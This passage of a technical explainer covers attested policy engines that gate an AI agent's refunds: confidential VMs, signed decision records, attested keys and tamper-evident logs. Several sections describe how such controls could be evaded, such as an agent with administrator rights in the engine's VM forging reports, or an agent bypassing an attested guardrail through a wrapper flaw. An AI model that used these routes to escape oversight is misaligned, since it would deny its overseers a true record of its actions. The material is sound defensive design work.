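| Extend a register | Every policy loaded since startup, in order | Some hardware has no such register |
| Restart for each change | The one policy in force | Too slow for data that changes often |
| Hash in every record | The policy behind each decision | The evidence disappears if the record does |

The shop would do best to combine them by fixing the engine's code and the policy-signing key at launch and having the engine put the hash in every decision record. Where the hardware has a register, it is worth adding because it would still show that the engine had loaded an unapproved bundle if somebody deleted all the afternoon's decision records.

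### Attesting the rules for future changes

Cloud customers have the same trouble with containers. Some processors can run a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the host's operating system shouldn't be able to read or change. It is one kind of *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area isolated by hardware. The processor measures the virtual machine's contents at launch. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes AMD's version, in which a security processor extends a digest with each page of memory that the host supplies, much as in the register rule.

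After the launch, though, the cloud provider's host tells the guest agent, a program inside the virtual machine, which containers to start. The report from launch can't cover those containers. A dishonest host could wait until the machine has passed attestation and received secret data, and then load a malicious container.

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) proposed attesting the rules for later changes. The customer writes an *execution policy*, also in Rego, that lists the permitted containers by hash, along with their commands and settings. At launch, the host puts the policy's hash in a field of the attestation report that nobody can change afterwards. The guest hashes the policy it has received and checks that the two hashes match. From then on, the guest agent consults the policy before each of 17 kinds of action, such as mounting a disk, creating a container or running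 a command.

The argument for safety is an induction. The machine starts in a state that the hardware has measured, and only actions that the policy permits can change that state. If the starting state is safe and every permitted action leads from a safe state to a safe state, then every state the machine can reach is safe, whatever actions the host requests.

The protection depends on the policy being sound, but no hardware checks that, so a careless policy attests just as well as a strict one. *Confidential Container Groups*, a 2024 follow-up by Johnson, Volos and colleagues, says that Parma can't protect users from a bad container that the customer has listed in the policy. Users have to read the policy and decide whether they accept it. *Configure*, a chapter of Red Hat's documentation for confidential containers, warns customers not to use the permissive default policy in production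 and tells them to disable at least the request that would let a cluster administrator run commands inside a container.

On the general benchmark SPEC2017, running in AMD's protected virtual machine slowed programs by 13 per cent on average, and the execution policy added less than 1 per cent to that. The slowdown ranged from 1 to 38 per cent across the benchmark's programs, and it was 26 per cent in a separate test that served a machine-learning model.

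Whether the report covers the shop's R-4 depends on where R-4 is stored. If it is a file inside the engine's container image, a chain of hashes links it to the report. The image's hash depends on the file, the execution policy lists the image's hash, and the report, which the processor signs, contains the execution policy's hash. Changing the refund limit then requires a new execution policy and a new virtual machine. If the engine instead downloads R-4 after it starts, the report covers only the engine, and the regulator needs a register or a hash in each record to verify R-4.

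Microsoft uses Parma in its Azure Container Instances service. An auditor who asks Microsoft's attestation service about a machine gets a signed token, and Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* prints a sample. These are the fields that would matter for the refund engine:

| Field in the token (shortened) | What it holds |
|---|---|
| launchmeasurement | The hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, including its operating system and guest agent |
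| hostdata | The SHA-256 hash of the execution policy |
| is-debuggable | Whether the machine is in debug mode, which should be "false" |
| reportdata | Data that software inside the machine supplied, usually the hash of a key |
| iat and exp | The times of issue and expiry, eight hours apart in the sample |

Eight hours is a long time for a refund policy that the engine can replace in seconds, though it is harmless for the execution policy, which is fixed for the machine's lifetime. Microsoft also provides the cloud here, supplies the guest system and operates the verifier. A regulator who doesn't want to depend on Microsoft for all three can ask for the processor's raw report and check it independently.

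Other services use the same idea. Contrast puts the hash of its startup document, which includes the policy, in the equivalent field on AMD or Intel processors, and halts startup if the document doesn't match. Its list of trusted values also specifies the keys that may authorise later changes. Microsoft previewed a similar feature on its Kubernetes service but scheduled the preview to end in March 2026 and pointed customers to Azure Container Instances and several other alternatives.

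*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025), a talk by a Microsoft engineer, gives a practical reason to attest a policy rather than log every command the way Linux logs files. Kubernetes adjusts the commands on their way to the container, so a verifier can't predict the exact log, but a policy can require a particular image and allow harmless variation in the settings. Kulke still ends by questioning whether policies are fully adequate. He lists very long-running programs, a category that includes a refund engine running for months, among the open problems.

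### Where to run the engine

The choice of machine determines what remains in the trusted computing base.

| Place | What the regulator still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Ordinary server with a TPM | The TPM, the firmware, the whole operating system, and every program and person with administrator rights |
| Enclave | The processor and its firmware, the engine, and any support code packed in with it |
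| Confidential virtual machine | The processor and its firmware, the guest operating system, and all privileged software inside the virtual machine |

A TPM with measured boot is cheap and common, but it only reports measurements and doesn't isolate the engine, so an administrator can let the machine start correctly and then change the engine's memory. It is a reasonable choice against malware that replaces files, but not against a dishonest operator. Linux also keeps one list of file measurements for the whole machine. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *In Containers We Trust?* (2023), a talk abstract, explains that these measurements can't attest a single container because they don't show which container a file belongs to.

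An *enclave* is a TEE for a single process, and Intel's SGX is the best-known example. Enclaves leave the least to trust, but ordinary programs rely on an operating system, and the one outside the enclave is untrusted. Designs that run containers in enclaves usually include a "library OS" that imitates part of an operating system, and Johnson and colleagues note that only some containers then run unmodified. Everything that enters from the real operating system also needs checking. A policy engine might suit an enclave better than most programs, since it mainly takes in a request and returns an answer, but someone still has to port it.

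A confidential virtual machine can run the engine unmodified, but the regulator then has to trust a complete guest operating system. A reference monitor is meant to be small enough to test completely, and a Linux kernel is far too large for that. Enclaves and confidential virtual machines both rely on the processor's protections, which researchers have sometimes broken.

A confidential virtual machine is probably the sensible choice for most organizations, but it matters more whether the agent runs in the same one. If it does, an agent that gains administrator rights there also controls the policy engine, and the launch measurements will still match. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by enforcing policy and keeping the log in a separately attested virtual machine.

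The sidecar belongs on the engine's side of that boundary. Attesting the engine alone did not stop the sidecar from turning 180 euros into 1,800. If the shop runs both in one attested machine, separate from the agent, and the execution policy blocks administrators' commands, an attacker can no longer alter the sidecar with just a password and has to find a flaw in the approved software. The payments service credential also has to stay in that machine, because an agent with its own copy could bypass both the engine and the sidecar.

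## Signing each decision and tying it to the attested engine

An attestation report can show that the approved engine started with R-4 loaded, but it contains nothing about order 7731. The regulator can rely on the record of the 180-euro refund only if it is linked to the attested engine in a way that the shop's administrators can't reproduce themselves. An ordinary signing key on the server isn't enough, because anyone with administrator rights can usually copy it.

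The engine can request a new attestation report for every decision, or it can create a signing key inside the protected machine and use one report to authenticate the key. How useful either method is depends on the record it protects.

### The fields and the forgeries they prevent

Once a signature covers the whole record, each field makes a particular forgery detectable.

| Field | Forgery it exposes |
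|---|---|
| Request identifier | Using one approval for two refunds |
| Hash of the arguments | Attaching the approval of 180 euros to a refund of 1,800 |
| Hash of the full policy input | Adding an approver's name after the decision |
| Policy hash | Presenting a decision made under a 2,000-euro limit as one made under R-4 |
| Engine version | Passing off an old engine with a known bug as the approved one |
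| Verdict | Turning a "deny" into an "allow" |
| Counter | Removing a record from the middle of a series |
| Time | Presenting last month's approval as today's |
| Reference to the attestation | Claiming that an unattested machine's record came from the attested engine |

The hash of the arguments must cover everything that determines the request's effect. For a refund, that means the action, the order, the amount and the currency, plus the destination account if the caller can choose one. It should cover nothing else, because the payments service must be able to compute the same hash from the request it receives. The payments service never receives the approver's name, so the name belongs in the separate hash of the policy input.

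The method for computing the policy hash needs to be published. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes one. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The engine hashes each policy file separately, lists the names and hashes in order, and hashes the list. If it joined the files before hashing them, different sets of files could produce the same hash, because a file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" gives the same joined text as "a" followed by "bc". The hash must also identify the policy in force at the time of the decision. In *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents on a local machine, the signed receipt includes the policy hash from the log entry written before the action. If the software instead recomputed the hash later from the file on disk, and an administrator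 had restored R-4 in the meantime, the record would identify the wrong policy.

Some published lists are longer. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, also requires the record to identify the person on whose behalf the agent acted and to include the session's context, any approvals, and the action's result. An engine that signs before the refund goes out can't know the result. Farley puts it in a second record, written afterwards, and warns auditors not to read an "allow" as evidence that the action was carried out.

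The counter and the time are the weakest fields because the engine writes both, and a compromised engine can write any value. Chueayen (2026) notes in another Internet-Draft, *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, that a valid signature shows that the issuer signed a certain time value, not that it signed at that time.

Hashing a value also doesn't always hide it. There are only 200,000 possible refunds of up to 2,000 euros in whole cents, and a laptop can hash them all almost instantly, so anyone who knows the order number can recover the amount from the hash. Chueayen tells operators to treat such a hash as possible personal data. Mixing a secret key into the hash would hide the amount, but outsiders could no longer recompute the hash. Farley's draft has an optional mode that adds a random value, or salt, to each field. The shop can then reveal a field and its salt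 to whoever needs to check that field.

### One fixed way of writing the record

A signature covers bytes, and the same request can be written in different bytes:

```json
{"order": 7731, "amount_eur": 180.0}
{"amount_eur":180,"order":7731}
```

Most programs would treat these two lines as equal, but they have different hashes. If the engine signs the upper line and a database later returns the lower one, a genuine record fails the signature check. Auditors who see this often will stop taking failures seriously.

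The reverse problem, where two programs read the same signed bytes differently, is more dangerous. Given `{"amount_eur":180,"amount_eur":1800}`, some JSON readers keep the first amount and others keep the last. An auditor's program could therefore read 180 while the payments service reads 1,800, even though the signature is valid. Chueayen's rules reject any record in which a field name appears twice.

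The remedy is to serialise the record in one prescribed way before signing. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that sorts the fields and removes the spaces. Chueayen's own rules are similar, with 180.0 written as 180 and accented letters left unescaped. Numbers cause the most trouble, so a shop that refunds 179.90 euros is better off storing the amount in whole cents.

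What a signature covers is easy to get wrong. Farley's draft allows two layouts whose signatures cover different bytes, so a correctly signed record fails if the checker applies the rule for the wrong layout. The draft credits two outside reviewers with finding contradictions in earlier versions about what the signature covers.

For the refund of 180 euros, the record could look like this (the values are invented and the hashes shortened):

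```json
{
  "payload": {
    "args_hash": "sha256:5be0...",
    "attestation": "sha256:c41d...",
    "counter": 1187,
    "decision_id": "d-90412",
    "engine_hash": "sha256:68a9...",
    "input_hash": "sha256:0f73...",
    "policy_hash": "sha256:25d2...",
    "time": "2026-11-12T09:30:04Z",
    "verdict": "allow"
  },
  "signature": "7ac2..."
}
```

The engine signs the payload without the line breaks, which are for human readers. The arguments hash comes from `{"action":"refund","amount_eur":180,"order":7731}`, and the input hash comes from the same fields plus `"approver":null`. The shop stores the full request separately, for anyone entitled to see it.

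### A new attestation report for every decision

An attestation report has a small field for data supplied by the software that requests it. On AMD's processors it holds 64 bytes, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), which is room for two SHA-256 hashes. The engine can use this field to tie a report to one decision:

1. The party that wants the proof, here the payments service, sends the engine a nonce, say 8802.
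2. The engine decides and writes the record in its fixed form. It leaves out the reference to the attestation, since the report doesn't exist yet.
3. The engine hashes the record together with the nonce and passes the result to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains this hash and the machine's measurements.
5. The payments service recomputes the hash from the record and 8802, compares it with the one in the report, and checks the signature and measurements as for any other report.

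The attestation report has to cover the decision record. If the record only cited a report, a forger could cite the same genuine report in a false record, as Sokolov (2026) points out in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*.

The hardware doesn't check the data it signs. If the agent ran in the same virtual machine as the engine and could also request reports, it could get a genuine report, with all the right measurements, for a decision the engine never made. The attested configuration must therefore allow only the engine to request reports.

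### A signing key that one report vouches for

With an attested key, the hardware has to sign only once:

1. When the engine starts, it creates a key pair in protected memory. The private key never leaves the machine.
2. The engine hashes the public key, an expiry time and a verifier's nonce, and passes the result to the hardware.
3. The hardware signs a report containing that hash and the measurements.
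4. The verifier checks the report and notes that, until the expiry time, this key belongs to the approved engine.
5. The engine signs each decision record with the key and puts the hash of the report in the record's attestation field.
6. When the key expires, the engine deletes it and starts again with a new one.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an Internet-Draft about records of AI model calls, details this construction for Intel TDX and for Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The draft forbids using the signing key for anything else. If the key also signed login tokens, an attacker might be able to get the engine to sign a "token" whose bytes were a valid decision record.

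Tsyrulnikov lists checks that a careless verifier would miss. The verifier must reject a machine that is in debug mode or has outdated, vulnerable firmware. It must also require the measurement that identifies the program. The program that writes the record chooses which measurements to copy into it, and on Intel's hardware the ones that identify the application are optional. A record without them could match the report perfectly and still not show which program was running.

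In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built both kinds of link into a system that lets regulators test AI agents. A monitor inside an Intel TDX machine compares each tool call with a plan and adds its decision to a hash chain. One hardware report covers the end of the chain, and a key created at startup signs each piece of evidence. The hardware report took about 3.5 to 4.5 milliseconds, and each signature took about 0.1 milliseconds.

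### Restarts, policy changes and theft

| Event | With a report for every decision | With an attested key |
|---|---|---|
| The engine restarts | The next report works as before | The key is gone, and the engine needs a new key and report |
| The policy changes | The next report shows it, if the engine extends a register | The report is out of date, and only the policy hash shows the change |
| An attacker gets in | The attacker can obtain false reports while inside | The attacker can copy the key and sign elsewhere until it expires |

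In both arrangements, the counter may reset to zero on restart. The number 1187 then identifies a single record only together with that record's report or key.

An engine with an attested key can handle policy changes easily by discarding the key whenever it activates a new bundle. It measures the bundle, creates another key and requests another report, which adds little overhead as long as policies change a few times a day. The engine must actually measure the bundle, though. KNOX determines which system calls each task may use and includes the list in its attested evidence, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware report doesn't show that the operating system applied the limits. They suggest extending a register with those limits.

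The two arrangements differ most in their exposure to theft. Without an engine key, an intruder can forge records only while inside the machine, so the forgeries stop when the shop removes the intruder. A thief who copies an engine key can forge records from anywhere. The thief can also backdate them, so an expiry time on the key limits the damage only if an outside log timestamps each record on arrival.

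Neither arrangement gives a later auditor much assurance about time. Tsyrulnikov notes that a nonce proves freshness only to the party that chose it, so an auditor a year later can't tell when the payments service picked the nonce 8802.

### What a report costs

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, measured 97.8 milliseconds to generate a report in a Nitro Enclave. If a machine generates reports one at a time, it can produce about ten a second. A company whose agents need 50 decisions a second, each with its own report, would need five machines, because 50 reports take about 4,900 milliseconds to generate.

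The engine can instead collect N records, build a Merkle tree over them, and put the root in a single report. Producing the report then takes an average of 98/N milliseconds per decision. Each record also needs its own proof of about log₂ N hashes to show that it belongs under the root.

| Records in a batch | Cost per decision | Time to fill at 50 a second | Hashes in each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
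| 1 | 98 ms | None | 0 |
| 5 | 19.6 ms | 0.1 s | 3 |
| 100 | 0.98 ms | 2 s | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 ms | 20 s | 10 |

Batches of five are just large enough to keep up, since each report takes 98 milliseconds and one is due every 100 milliseconds. A batch of a thousand adds about as little overhead per record as signing with a key, but its first record waits 20 seconds for a report. Until the report arrives, the payments service can't check the decision before paying, and a crash would leave the whole batch without hardware evidence. KNOX has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its report comes at the end of a run. If a run is interrupted, a verifier can accept its record only as an unfinished fragment.

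An attested key that lasts an hour would cover 180,000 decisions at this rate. Signing them all at 0.1 milliseconds each would take 18 seconds of computing, and the key's attestation report would add a tenth of a second. A separate report for each decision would take 17,640 seconds, or nearly five hours.

These figures depend heavily on the hardware. On AMD's processors, *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured 4.4 milliseconds per report. The machine handled requests one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests took 44 milliseconds. At that speed, the shop could get a report for every refund. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in computer games, needed 2.1 seconds for each quote from Intel's built-in TPM, which is fewer than 2,000 an hour. Attestation that covers a graphics processor is also slow, and *EnclaveX* (2026) measured 1.16 seconds for a complete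 one.

For most shops, an attested key that lasts about an hour is probably best. A separate attestation report for each decision makes sense when the decisions are rare and expensive, such as refunds above 200 euros, where nobody will notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

### Sokolov's four cases

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the link between a record and a report using a software TPM emulator on one ordinary computer. A simulated startup filled four registers, one of them with a stand-in for the hash of an AI model. Sokolov then wrote an artificial record of an agent's action, hashed its outcome together with a fresh nonce, and had the emulated TPM include the result in a signed quote. A short program then checked the signature, the nonce and the registers.

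| Case | What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing | Attested |
| Changed measurement | Put a different hash in the model's register | Contested |
| Replayed quote | Sent the old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | Paired the old quote with a different outcome | Rejected |

The results on the right are half of a two-part verdict. The other half covers permission, which can be Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. The halves are kept separate because a single "valid" or "invalid" would hide what went wrong. If the record of the kettle refund shows a proper "allow" under R-4, but the machine's register reads 37 instead of 86, the verdict is "Authorised, Contested", because the permission is in order but the machine that produced the record isn't the approved one. An "Unauthorised, Attested" verdict would mean that the engine was genuine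 but the refund lacked valid permission.

The experiment tried only three of the nine possible pairs, those that begin with "Authorised". Sokolov acknowledges its other limits: the emulated TPM offers no hardware protection, the checking program skipped the chip maker's certificates, the record was artificial, and nobody hashed a real model. The four cases show that the protocol's parts work together, but they don't test whether it withstands an attack.

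For the later Internet-Draft, Sokolov submitted quotes from the emulated TPM to Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison accepted the good state and rejected a changed measurement and a quote with one altered byte. But its sample scheme for TPMs never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent, so an old quote could have passed. Sokolov didn't try a replay in this run. The nonce would give a shop no protection if the regulator's verifier didn't check it, even if the shop followed the protocol perfectly.

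### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues asked whether users of somebody else's AI agent can tell that it runs the safety filter, or guardrail, its developer advertises. They used a working agent and real protected hardware, putting an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program in a Nitro Enclave. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and controls everything that goes in and out. For each message, the wrapper hashes the user's input and the agent's response and requests a new report containing the hash.

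The agent was the open-source OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.1. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | Ordinary server | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
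| Response in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Most of this delay comes from encryption and from relaying network traffic into and out of the enclave. The report adds another 98 milliseconds, and a user needs about 5 milliseconds to verify it. These percentages don't apply to a refund engine, where checking R-4 takes very little time and the report would account for most of the delay.

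The enclave also has to keep a whole operating system and the guardrail's software in memory, which requires a larger machine. Jin and colleagues paid $0.192 an hour, over 18 times the $0.0104 for a small server that could run the agent unprotected, but the difference is only about $130 a month.

In simulated tampering, verification failed in all 10 trials with a modified guardrail, all 100 with one altered byte in the report, and all 100 with an altered response. These trials confirm that the software performs its checks, but they provide little evidence of how the system would withstand a determined attacker, who would look for a flaw in the wrapper or the hardware.

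The guardrails themselves did much worse. Llama Guard caught 54 per cent of the unsafe texts, and 41 per cent of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81 per cent of the false claims, and 29 per cent of the claims it flagged were true. A user could therefore have valid proof that a guardrail had checked and passed an answer that was harmful. Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety. Since the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test outputs against it until something gets through. And if a flaw in the wrapper lets the private agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting what the developer loads to text prompts that can't execute.

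Another gap is that Llama Guard ran on an outside company's service, which the wrapper called over the network. The report shows that the wrapper was programmed to call that service, but not which model answered. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

### Who holds the key in current formats

Several formats for decision records appeared in 2026, and most of them leave the signing key with the operator.

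| Format | Who signs | Protected hardware | How it identifies the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | The issuer | Not required | An optional hash that outsiders can recompute |
| Chueayen | The issuer | Not required | A list of names |
| AgentBound | The agent, then a governance service | Not required | Version numbers and a hash |
| Tsyrulnikov | A program inside a TEE | Required for any claim that the record came from a TEE | A text label |

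The issuer is whoever runs the software that makes the records. Figuera notes that the reference program for Farley's format signs for the operator of the proxy it runs in. In the refund example, that operator is the shop. Chueayen states that a record in that format can't show when it existed, which model ran or whether any decisions are missing.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design called AgentBound, in which the agent signs the record and then the service that made the decision signs both the record and the agent's signature. This would help in a dispute between them, since neither could change the record alone. It doesn't protect against an operator who controls both keys, and the design assumes that no key is ever compromised. Kaul and colleagues haven't published test results yet.

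Under Farley's draft, verifiers must not accept a public key just because it arrives inside the record, since a forger can create a key pair, sign a false record and enclose the matching public key. Farley added the rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed this gap. The rule requires an independent source for the key, which the hardware report provides when the key is attested.

None of the three Internet-Drafts fits the refund engine as it stands. Chueayen's and Tsyrulnikov's drafts both require verifiers to reject records with unknown fields. This keeps verifiers simple, but it prevents the shop from adding a counter to Chueayen's format or a policy hash to Tsyrulnikov's. Farley's draft lets implementers define new record types, so the easiest route is probably to define one with a counter and an attestation reference, and to sign each record with a key that the engine creates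 inside the TEE. All three drafts are individual proposals, not standards, and expire in early 2027 unless renewed.

### A genuine decision and a correct one

An attested signature shows where a decision came from, but not whether it was right. For a policy like R-4, anyone can check that without special hardware, because R-4 is deterministic and the same inputs always give the same verdict. An auditor confirms that the stored request matches the input hash, obtains the policy and data that match the policy hash, and runs the policy on the request with that data. The amount of 180 is below 200, so the verdict should be "allow", which matches the recorded decision.

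The two checks catch different faults:

| What went wrong | Attested signature | Running the policy again |
|---|---|---|
| A forger wrote a plausible record of a decision nobody made | Exposes it | Finds nothing |
| A bug in the approved engine allowed 900 euros without an approver | Finds nothing | Exposes it |
| The engine received 180 as the amount when the agent had asked for 900 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

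The forger in the top row can also run R-4, so they will invent a request that passes it. In the bottom row, everything after the false input is correct.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* uses signed facts, each tied to one action, to protect against false inputs. For a refund of 900 euros, the engine would issue a random identifier, and the approvals server would sign a statement containing that identifier, the approver and an expiry time. Nobody could then reuse the approval for another refund. The engine can check that the approvals server signed the statement, but not whether the statement is true. Farley warns that a company could sign supporting evidence with a second key of its own, so a verifier also has to know that somebody else controls the key.

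To run the policy again, the auditor needs the stored values of any counters, times or lookups that influenced the verdict. This doesn't work when a language model makes the judgement, because a second run may give a different answer. Fixing the model's random choices may not prevent this, Sokolov explains, because processors that do many sums in parallel can add the numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. For such decisions, the auditor can establish which model made the judgement and test how often it errs, but can't recompute the individual verdict. KNOX, which uses a language model to decide whether an agent's disclosures comply with privacy law, blocked between 82 and 100 per cent of the unlawful disclosures and allowed between 90 and 96 per cent of the lawful ones, depending on which model ran the agent.

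A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, which is useful where the auditor isn't allowed to see them. The shop could prove that a request with a given input hash gives "allow" under the policy with a given policy hash, without disclosing the customer's details. The auditor then doesn't need to run the policy again, but still needs the attested signature, because anyone with a suitable request could produce the proof, whether or not the engine ever made the decision. The proof also has to be tied to one record, or somebody could attach it to a different one. Farley therefore requires it to include a hash that covers the record's hidden fields.

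Jin and colleagues say such proofs require a prohibitive amount of computation for AI models, and they treat TEEs as the practical alternative. R-4 is tiny by comparison, so a proof for it would probably be feasible, although most of the work would go into proving the hashes. If the auditor may see the request, rerunning the policy is simpler.

Such a proof can also come before the decision. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, an agent can do a calculation with approved code and submit a zero-knowledge proof or a TEE's attestation as evidence that the code ran correctly. The support agent could prove that it calculated the 180 euros for the kettle set from the prices on the order. The prices would still have to come from a source the regulator trusts.

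## Storing decision records so that later changes show

The engine's signature protects the wording of the refund record, but the shop's administrators control the disk that holds the file of records. They can delete the record or restore an older copy of the file, and anyone who obtains the signing key can replace the record with another. Preventing deletion requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Cryptography can't prevent deletion, but it can ensure that someone outside the shop is able to detect it.

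### A key that changes after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log for a machine that an attacker might one day take over. The machine starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere. It seals each entry with a *message authentication code* (MAC), a keyed hash that only someone with the key can compute or check. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

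Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

A toy version of H squares a four-digit key and keeps the middle four of the eight digits. The square of 4271 is 18,241,441, so the next key is 2414.

| Entry | Refund | Key that seals it | Key left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 euros | 4271 | 2414 |
| 2 | 180 euros | 2414 | 8273 |
| 3 | 95 euros | 8273 | 4425 |

An intruder who breaks in after the third entry finds only the key 4425. To change the 180 to 1,800, the intruder would need to make a new seal with 2414, which the machine has erased. Computing the next key takes one multiplication, but recovering an earlier one requires finding a number whose square has the right middle digits. With four-digit keys, the intruder can try all 10,000 possibilities. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse SHA-256. The trusted computer still has 4271, so it can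 recompute every key and check every seal.

Each seal covers a hash chain, so one correct seal shows that all the entries before it are unchanged. The intruder can cut off the last two entries but can't continue the log from there, because the next entry would need the value 2414. The machine also writes a special entry when it closes a log, so a file that ends without one may have been cut short.

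The protection covers only entries written before the break-in. The intruder can use 4425 to seal a fourth entry of their choosing, and every entry after that. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken control.

The starting key is a bigger problem for the shop. If the shop keeps a copy of 4271, it can rewrite its whole history. If the regulator keeps one, the regulator can forge entries too. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter make a related objection, that the public can't verify such schemes. Jason Holt extended the idea to digital signatures. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey called this "far more practical". Outsiders can check signatures, but a dishonest shop could still save its old private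 keys unless the engine creates and erases them inside attested hardware.

### Checkpoints

Whoever holds both the log and the signing key can recompute and re-sign a hash chain from any point, so someone else has to hold a checkpoint.

Suppose the shop sends the payments company a signed checkpoint every day at noon, giving the number of records and the latest hash. If one day's checkpoint covers 1,000 records and somebody changes record 301 that afternoon, the recomputed hash of record 1,000 no longer matches the one the payments company holds. The checkpoint is about a hundred bytes long and contains no customer data. It doesn't cover record 1,001, which can be rewritten without causing a mismatch until the next day's checkpoint.

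The shop contacts the payments company for every refund anyway, so it could include its latest hash in each request. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a two-way version, in which machines exchange their latest hashes and each records the other's in its own log. An attacker would then have to rewrite both logs to change one convincingly.

### Finding one refund among 1,000

With a plain hash chain, the regulator needs every entry from 301 to 1,000 to connect the refund to the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead. By their figures, the proof for one event in a log of 80 million takes up 800 megabytes with a hash chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core.

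Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses almost the same tree. Under the rules that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out, the log splits its records at the largest power of two below the total, here into 512 and 488, and splits each part again in the same way. If the kettle refund is record 301, its *inclusion proof* consists of ten hashes:

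| Step | The shop supplies the hash of | The regulator's result now covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record 302 | 301–302 |
| 2 | Records 303–304 | 301–304 |
| 3 | Records 297–300 | 297–304 |
| 4 | Records 289–296 | 289–304 |
| 5 | Records 305–320 | 289–320 |
| 6 | Records 257–288 | 257–320 |
| 7 | Records 321–384 | 257–384 |
| 8 | Records 385–512 | 257–512 |
| 9 | Records 1–256 | 1–512 |
| 10 | Records 513–1,000 | 1–1,000 |

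The regulator hashes record 301, joins the result with the hash in the first row, hashes again, and continues down the table, always putting the hash of the earlier records first. The last result must equal the root in the checkpoint. The proof is 320 bytes and discloses no other customer's refund. If the shop had altered record 301, it would need a different set of ten hashes that led to the same root, and finding one would amount to breaking SHA-256.

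The rules also put a byte with value 0 before each record and a byte with value 1 before each pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could present two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as a record.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof links a record to one root, but the shop could build a new tree tomorrow without record 301. A *consistency proof* shows that a later root covers all the earlier records, unchanged and in the same order.

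Suppose the payments company saved the root when the log had 512 records, and the log now has 1,000. The proof is a single hash covering records 513 to 1,000. The company hashes its old root together with this hash and should get the new root. Other sizes can take more hashes. For a log that grows from three records to seven, Laurie and colleagues give a proof with four hashes, which cover records 1 and 2 together, record 3, record 4, and records 5 to 7. The first two hashes rebuild the old root, and all four rebuild the new one. Since the same hashes go into both roots, the first three records can't have changed. At 1,000 records the proof never exceeds 11 hashes.

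These proofs expose tampering only if someone demands them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows nobody will audit a particular checkpoint, it can alter the records that checkpoint covers without being detected. They have clients pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest.

### Witnesses

Consistency proofs don't rule out a split history. The shop could keep one log for the regulator and another for the payments company, and each log's consistency proofs would be valid. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade their audits this way, so its users have to treat it as a trusted third party.

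The usual remedy is a *witness*. A draft standard by Mih (2026) defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives checkpoints, verifies that they are consistent with earlier ones, and keeps or countersigns them. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint from each log. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough countersignatures.

With three witnesses and two required signatures, two conflicting histories need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse. In general, if there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, any two accepted checkpoints have at least 2q − n witnesses in common. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the shop would therefore have to corrupt at least three witnesses. However, under this stricter rule the log could not issue acceptable checkpoints if two witnesses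 went offline.

This works only if the readers rely on the same group of witnesses. If the regulator and the payments company each choose their own, the shop can show each group a different log. A witness's first countersignature also proves little, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one, so the shop should appoint witnesses when it starts the log. Witnesses see only hashes, so they can't tell whether a record is true.

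### Where to put the checkpoints

| Place | What the parties must agree on in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Who keeps the device and who may inspect it | Its keeper could replace the whole device |
| Timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time | Which authority, and which certificates prove its signature | It will stamp two conflicting histories |
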